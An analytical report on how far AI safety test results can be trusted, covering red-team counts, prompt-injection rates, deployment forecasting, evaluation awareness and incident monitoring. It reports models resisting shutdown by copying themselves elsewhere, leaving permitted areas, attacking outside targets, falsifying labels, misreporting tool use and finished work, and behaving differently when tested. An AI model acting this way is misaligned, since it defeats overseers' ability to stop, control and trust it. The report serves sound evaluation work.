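Averages hide some of Beam's worst behaviour. Reflection ran 20 audits on each of 16 scenarios to see whether Beam would weaken the controls on it. For "unauthorized persistence", such as continuing to run after an authorised stop, the violation rate was 0.3 across three scenarios. Every violation came from one scenario, in which Beam learned that a permanent shutdown would interrupt its job. It started copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish, usually after acknowledging that this was not allowed, and did not tell anyone. If each scenario contributed about the same number of audits, Beam did this roughly 90% of the time in that scenario. Reflection calls the overall rates low, but the rate in that scenario matters more to a company that needs to shut down an agent in the middle of a job.

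### Five episodes and twenty people

Gray Swan also tested whether Beam would break a stated rule to complete a task. Beam adopted an insecure fix in six of 44 episodes. When it could finish a hacking exercise only by leaving the permitted area, it left in four of five episodes. It did not send credentials to a fake web address in any of five episodes, but a model that sends them 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of that result.

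These counts are more useful than the adjectives Reflection uses to describe some of its other results. For example, Reflection writes that Beam "reliably handles routine, well-scoped exploitation", but Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy hacking puzzles (64%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 87%).

The biology trial had 20 participants without a scientific education, who spent five hours planning a laboratory task with either Beam or Kimi K3, an older open-weight model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group's higher average came mostly from one person, who scored 56. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model materially helps novices. No group worked without a model, so the trial could not measure how much either model helped. The single score of 56 may also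 matter more than the 17 zeros when the harm being assessed is rare and catastrophic.

### The version that customers get

Beam's weights come in three levels of numerical precision because lower precision needs less memory. Reflection ran its safety suite on all three and found refusal rates between 88.5% and 89.7%. A retailer who runs one of the compressed versions therefore has safety results for that version.

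Other results apply less readily when someone else deploys or fine-tunes Beam. The policy against injected instructions is part of Mirror, the software in which Reflection runs Beam, so a shop that uses different software has to add the policy itself. Reflection also recommends Beam as a base for fine-tuning, but its safety chapter describes no test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests afterward. This is a serious omission for an open-weight model, since an attacker can retrain it too.

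The hacking test, by contrast, may understate what Beam can do. Reflection had not tuned Mirror for hacking, and it acknowledges that better software could raise the score materially. Criminals who download Beam can write such software themselves.

Benchmark scores can also exclude part of what a customer would use. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and that Fable's published results left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). If customers' tasks sometimes go to the fallback model too, buyers need a score that includes those tasks.

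### A safeguard that changed before release

To prevent biological misuse, OpenAI trains GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate classifiers to block dangerous requests and replies. SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested the model with the classifiers switched off. In this condition, the model refused 2.1% of requests on a benchmark about evading the checks that companies make before they sell synthetic DNA, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them.

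SecureBio reported this on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the version without classifiers refused every request on the benchmark. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

Every version with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the failure. SecureBio found out how weak the other layer had become by testing without the classifiers. The failure matters because an attacker may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and because OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users.

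The 2.1% needs interpretation because, in some of the cases that did not count as refusals, the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help. That reduced the immediate danger, but SecureBio thought the same advice might still apply to a harmful sequence.

SecureBio's second test shows that OpenAI changed the behaviour SecureBio had complained about. It is weaker evidence about other requests, because SecureBio retested the updated model on the same benchmark the model had failed before the update. A new set of requests that OpenAI could not have prepared for would better test how far the fix extends.

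According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI itself also found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it partly fixed this by tightening their rules for refusing high-risk requests. Stricter rules can also turn away honest users, so a buyer should look for the refusal rate on harmless requests as well.

### Missing numerators and denominators

Few audits have measured how completely developers report such tests. In July 2026, Kaur described a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models. Only one measured outcome came with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the disclosures explained how the test items depended on each other, which determines how many independent trials a test contains.

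The share of prompts that produce harmful responses can differ from the share of responses that are harmful. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts that produce harmful responses. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and a user receives only one. The card did not give the total number of harmful responses. If one was enough to count a prompt, the total could be anything from four to 20, or between 0.24% and 1.2% of all responses.

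Nine documents are a small sample, and Kaur presents the full audit as separate work. The Beam report does better on the first point, since it gives exact counts for some tests and the number of trials for others, but it does no better on the second. Some of its numbers are also inconsistent. Reflection writes that Gray Swan tested 50 biological scenarios, but the breakdown by subject totals 150, and the chemical scenarios have the same discrepancy. Gray Swan may have chosen each 50 from a larger pool, but Reflection should have made the denominator clear.

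Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm, including the exact counts, what counts as one trial, the number of responses per prompt and the strongest claim that the result supports. Kaur argues that developers already hold nearly all the necessary data. This is true of the counts but less so of the rate at which a red team breaks into acceptably safe models, which Kaur elsewhere calls hard to estimate.

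A percentage can look precise even when the number of trials isn't given. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had refused 91.5% of requests on its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 200 trials, a result of 91.5% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and with 2,000 trials the margin would be about one. A gap of more than 30 points would be convincing with either number of trials, but a gap of three points would be convincing only with 2,000.

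### Attack results that a buyer can use

Anthropic's 212-page card of February 2026 gives more detail. According to VentureBeat, it breaks down the success rates of prompt injection by type of agent, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. In one setting, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

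If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have reached 79%. The slow rise suggests that attacks succeeded early on some targets and almost never on others. The retailer could use these figures to decide how many suspicious messages to allow before suspending an account, which it could not do with a single average.

However, a developer that publishes a rate of 57.1% may lose a sale to one that publishes a rate near zero from an easier test. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in its card for GPT-5.2, though a buyer who looked only at the scores would have missed it. OpenAI wrote that both sets of injection attacks came from the same data it had used for training, so they did not represent the model's ability to handle new attacks.

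Developers also change their cards after release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had added prompt injection results to its GPT-5.6 card by August 2026. Attacks seldom worked in direct chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which matters for an agent that reads email. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The retailer should therefore keep a dated copy of whatever it relied on and check for later changes.

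### How independent the testers are

A developer that wants to release a model also chooses most of the tests, hires many of the testers and decides what to publish. It can give a favourable impression without falsifying anything, for example by putting the better of two results in the summary or by stopping testing once the scores are good enough.

Outside firms reduce this problem, but they may depend on the developer in other ways. Gray Swan supplied jailbreaks and agent scenarios for Beam's safety training and later ran the commissioned attack test. Handshake and Mercor wrote conversations for Reflection's safety suite and also did the red teaming. Beam may therefore have been trained on attacks similar to those in the tests, which would make it look more robust than it is. Gray Swan still found failures, and its results were among the least flattering in the report.

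SecureBio worked more independently on GPT-6.2. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. It also published its own findings, so readers can compare them with OpenAI's card. It still relied on OpenAI for access to the versions without safeguards, and had 18 days between first access and final report.

Government testers, who have no product to sell, provide additional evidence. According to Mowshowitz, AISI found misaligned behaviour in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI included the finding in the model's card. The table of contents of OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra card lists sections on outside tests by AISI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

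Kaur argues that better statistics cannot remove developers' conflict of interest. Kaur wants developers to register their categories of harm, sampling plans and decision rules in advance, and independent bodies to judge whether the tests could support the developers' claims. Registration would let outsiders notice when a planned test has no published result. An independent reviewer would be more useful for identifying tests the developer had never thought of, since those would not be registered.

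### Reasons for keeping details back

Developers have some good reasons to withhold material. In the biology trial, the experts who built Reflection's scoring guide left out several important steps so that the guide would not help anyone make a weapon. Irregular keeps its hacking puzzles private so that models cannot memorise the solutions. The law also restricts what companies may test. For child sexual abuse, Reflection used only the text-based tests that it could legally run.

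Developers have reason to keep dangerous questions, answers and working attacks secret, because publishing them could help someone build a weapon or cheat on a benchmark. That risk doesn't justify leaving out the number of trials, the number of failures, the attacker's budget or the version tested, since none of these would help anyone do either.

Reflection plans to publish its own safety suite in the weeks after Beam's release. Outsiders will then be able to check the 88.9% and run the same conversations on other models. Developers will also be able to train on those conversations, so the suite will be most informative about models finished before it was published.

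## Whether test results hold up in use

Developers write their release documents before most customers have used the model. To learn whether the tests predict what those customers will encounter, someone has to compare the results with ordinary use. NIST tried this on a small scale in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot, which it reported in November 2025.

### Three tests of the same applications

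Amironesei and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each was a chatbot for one or more of three everyday tasks: planning a trip, suggesting food that suits a person's diet, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot. NIST used these harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious ones. For example, a spoiler stood for private or dangerous information, and an invented landmark stood for any confident falsehood. An application also broke its rules if it withheld something it was allowed to share, so it could not do well by refusing everything.

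According to NIST's design document for the programme, the pilot used scripted prompts to confirm what an application could do, red teaming to provoke failures, and field testing to examine the good and bad effects of regular use. Field testers planned a trip or a meal of their own, wrote as many messages as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators judged 508 of the resulting dialogues. NIST combined their answers with the questionnaires in a "measurement tree", a method set out in *Branching Out* (2025). The tree combines individual answers into a score for each kind of test, then combines those scores into one for the application. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The table gives the three examples that NIST (2025) published.

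| | Travel | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

On the scripted prompts alone, the travel application looked safer than it was in the field, and the meal planner looked riskier. The most likely reason is the choice of prompts. There were only five for travel, eight for meals and three for television. The travel prompts concerned a weekend in Baltimore's Inner Harbor, a well-documented destination about which a chatbot is less likely to invent details. Red-teamers looked for fictional landmarks and impossible routes, and field testers asked about their own trips.

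The meal prompts all concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, but the food had to suit a vegetarian, then someone with a nut allergy, then someone with coeliac disease. One prompt included the request "the more raw, the better". Few people planning a real dinner would ask for all that, so the script was probably harder than ordinary use. It produced a worse score than the red team did.

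Differences in scoring explain less of the disagreement between the tests. Only the red-team and field scores include the testers' own opinions. Field testers rated the travel application less risky than the annotators did (1.67 against 3.06), perhaps because a traveller can't tell that a route is wrong until she takes it. But the disagreement remains when those opinions are left out. On the five questions that annotators answered for all three tests, the travel application averages 0.72, 3.04 and 2.13, and the meal planner averages 6.30, 3.41 and 2.84.

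In each example the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores, so the meal planner's 6.30 depends entirely on eight prompts. Using the highest score is cautious, but like any worst-case score, it may partly reflect chance, because the test is small.

Annotators also had trouble deciding what counted as a failure. Of their 964 answers about whether an application had violated its rules, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 were "unable to determine". The other 223 contained no verdict because of the annotator's answer to an earlier question. Excluding those 223, 15% of the answers were undecided. The share of violations would be 25% if none of the undecided cases was a violation and 40% if all of them were. A second, "calibrated" count had no undecided answers, and 49 of its 267 verdicts (18%) were violations.

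NIST warns readers not to compare the columns, because each covers a different application and task. The travel application's lower field score could mean that it is better built, or that train times are easier to get right than allergies. NIST could rank applications only by giving them the same task. It is also still working on how to measure the uncertainty in the scores.

In the pilot, the scripted test was too lenient in one case and too harsh in another, so the retailer cannot correct its own scripted results by adding a fixed safety margin. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run evaluations of this kind.

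### Forecasts from real conversations

NIST's staff had to imagine what people would ask. A developer whose earlier model is already in use can start from what people did ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of an earlier model, with identifying details removed.
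2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Count each kind of bad reply with an automated grader. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The team tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" is OpenAI's name for when the model uses the web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something.

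| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. For example, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts, but in actual use they fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies,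 as the simulation had forecast.

The 12 out of 13 figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 20, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, the team also tested a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average.

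The forecasts that the team registered before GPT-5.4's release did not clearly beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. These beat the difficult prompts but not the assumption of no change. The team later corrected two errors that had favoured its own method, and the lead over the difficult prompts shrank.

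The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common in use as predicted. The simulation had wrongly forecast a fall. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The retailer's replay of old emails therefore needs a payment system that responds like the real one, including its delays and error messages.

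The same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome figure, so the two can match closely even if both are wrong. A grader that missed half of all fabricated facts, for example, would do so both before and after release. For a typical category, the rate in use also varied more while one model was deployed than it changed between that model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the instructions.

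OpenAI's forecasts left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through its API. The retailer's agent uses the API and reads customers' photographs, so the forecasts provide little evidence about how it will behave. The retailer can instead apply the method to messages in its own mailbox, though any sample of past inputs has limits.

### Public conversations and simulated tools

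Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, could serve as a substitute. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models to forecast how often failures would occur in use. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to choose between two similar models.

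The forecasts were much worse for agent-related behaviour, such as false claims about tools or finished work, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. An outsider testing the shop's agent this way would need a public collection of agents' work, which would be harder to share without exposing customers.

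Replaying an agent's work is difficult even for the developer, because an unreleased model should not make real payments or delete real files. Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the responses that the tools would have given. They then gave a judge model one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the simulator had access to the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

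OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the flags are independent, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because customers' tasks differ from its engineers'.

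### When a model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary work, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it may behave worse for customers than its results suggest. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of some behavioural tests.

Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognises tests. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its behaviour and, separately, for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. The table gives the share of transcripts that each method flagged.

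| | Real use | Simulated use | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model identifies a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The first row measures what a model can work out when someone asks, which may differ from what it considered while doing the task. Many clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. The other two rows count only what the model wrote down, so they give a minimum for what it considered. By all three measures, simulated use was much closer to real use than the conventional tests were.

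Later models have shown more awareness of being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original transcripts, which came from several models. To check whether this explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI dropped every task on which either model had shown such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is useful, but it too misses awareness that a model did not write down.

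Apollo Research, which tested Astra for three days before release, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often, in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had so little time to test it.

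Anthropic's models show the same ability. *Overview*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from an audit of its behaviour.

How far a good test result can be trusted depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model would break a rule in 2% of runs if it took them all to be real, but never breaks it when it suspects a test. If it recognises a random half of the runs as tests, the tester measures 1%, which is half the true rate. If it recognises exactly the runs in which it would otherwise break the rule, the tester measures zero and learns nothing about the true rate. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated tests.

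A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a bad result weaker evidence of danger. The UK's AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the 60 runs are less worrying. But AISI points out that other companies' models have acted against real targets after wrongly calling parts of an environment simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a test does little to protect outsiders.

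Evaluation awareness matters most in tests of whether a model will choose to break a rule. It probably matters less for ordinary mistakes, since an agent that cannot read a blurred photograph won't be able to read it just because it suspects a test. The retailer can still make its red-team copy of the shop more realistic by giving the invented customers plausible names, order histories and spelling mistakes.

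### What incident records leave out

Once a system is in use, monitoring can show directly how it behaves. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report from March, describes the difficulties of monitoring, based on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report is evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how often systems fail.

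Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and some did not know what to measure or how to respond to unusual results. A developer also may not know how people use its model unless the business that deployed it reports back, and that business may have no legal right to share customers' conversations. NIST lists basic open questions, including how often to monitor and how to balance automated checks with human ones.

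Public databases of AI incidents do little to fill this gap. Rao and colleagues note that each database uses its own criteria, and that the term "AI incident" has no clear definition. One participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". The databases are therefore more likely to include a chatbot that insults a celebrity than one that underpays a thousand refunds without attracting press attention.

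Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often a system fails, because it would leave out how many times people used the system. Suppose one supplier's agents have 12 recorded incidents and another's have three. If the first supplier's agents handled 40 million conversations and the second's handled one million, the first had 0.3 incidents per million conversations and the second had three. Suppliers rarely publish usage totals in a form that matches the incidents. The number of recorded incidents also depends on how much people use the system, how often it fails, how often someone notices, and how often that person reports it, so a change in any of these could double the count from one year to the next.

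The shop's complaints have the same defect. A customer who receives too little will write in, but one who receives a refund she was not owed probably won't. The retailer would do better to check a random sample, and it would find more wrong refunds by sampling refunds than by sampling all conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to a wrong refund, staff who read 1,000 random conversations would find 0.1 wrong refunds on average. But all 100 of the month's wrong refunds are among the 20,000 refunds the agent pays, so a random sample of 1,000 refunds would contain about five. Staff should also sample refused requests to find refunds that the agent wrongly withheld.

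Incidents are more useful as material for new tests than as statistics. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, and built adversarial tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built another test that offers agents a forbidden shortcut during very hard hacking problems. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in none. Such a test is well suited to catching a repeat of a known incident, but the next incident may be quite different.

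### Releasing to a few users first

Releasing a model in stages can limit the damage from failures that testing missed. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned general release within weeks, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a quicker schedule, in which a limited set of organisations got the model on the first day and other customers got it over the following days.

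Early use becomes a further test only if someone decides in advance what to measure and what result would stop the release. Suppose the retailer sends a random 10% of conversations to a new version of its agent for a month and leaves the rest with the old one. Because assignment is random, both versions face the same season, promotions and delivery delays. If the new version makes wrong refunds at the old rate of one in 10,000 conversations, it should make about ten in its 100,000 conversations. If the retailer withdraws the new version at 18 or more, it would reject an equally good version only about 1.4% of the time. It would withdraw a version with twice the old error rate about 70% of the time, provided staff find every wrong refund.

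A smaller first stage exposes fewer customers to a faulty version but provides less evidence about it. With 1% of conversations, the retailer would expect one wrong refund, and a version with twice the error rate would often produce one or none. The retailer could start at 1% for a few days to catch obvious faults, such as refunding everyone, and then move to 10% for the main comparison.

The first users may also differ from later ones. Trusted partners have signed agreements and have little reason to attack the model, so a preview without attacks is weak evidence of how the model will handle criminals. The shop's random 10% is better evidence because it includes dishonest customers in their usual proportion. But a fraudster who finds a working message in the first week may save it until the new version handles every email, so the shop should keep the refund limit and the daily ceiling in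 place after the last stage.
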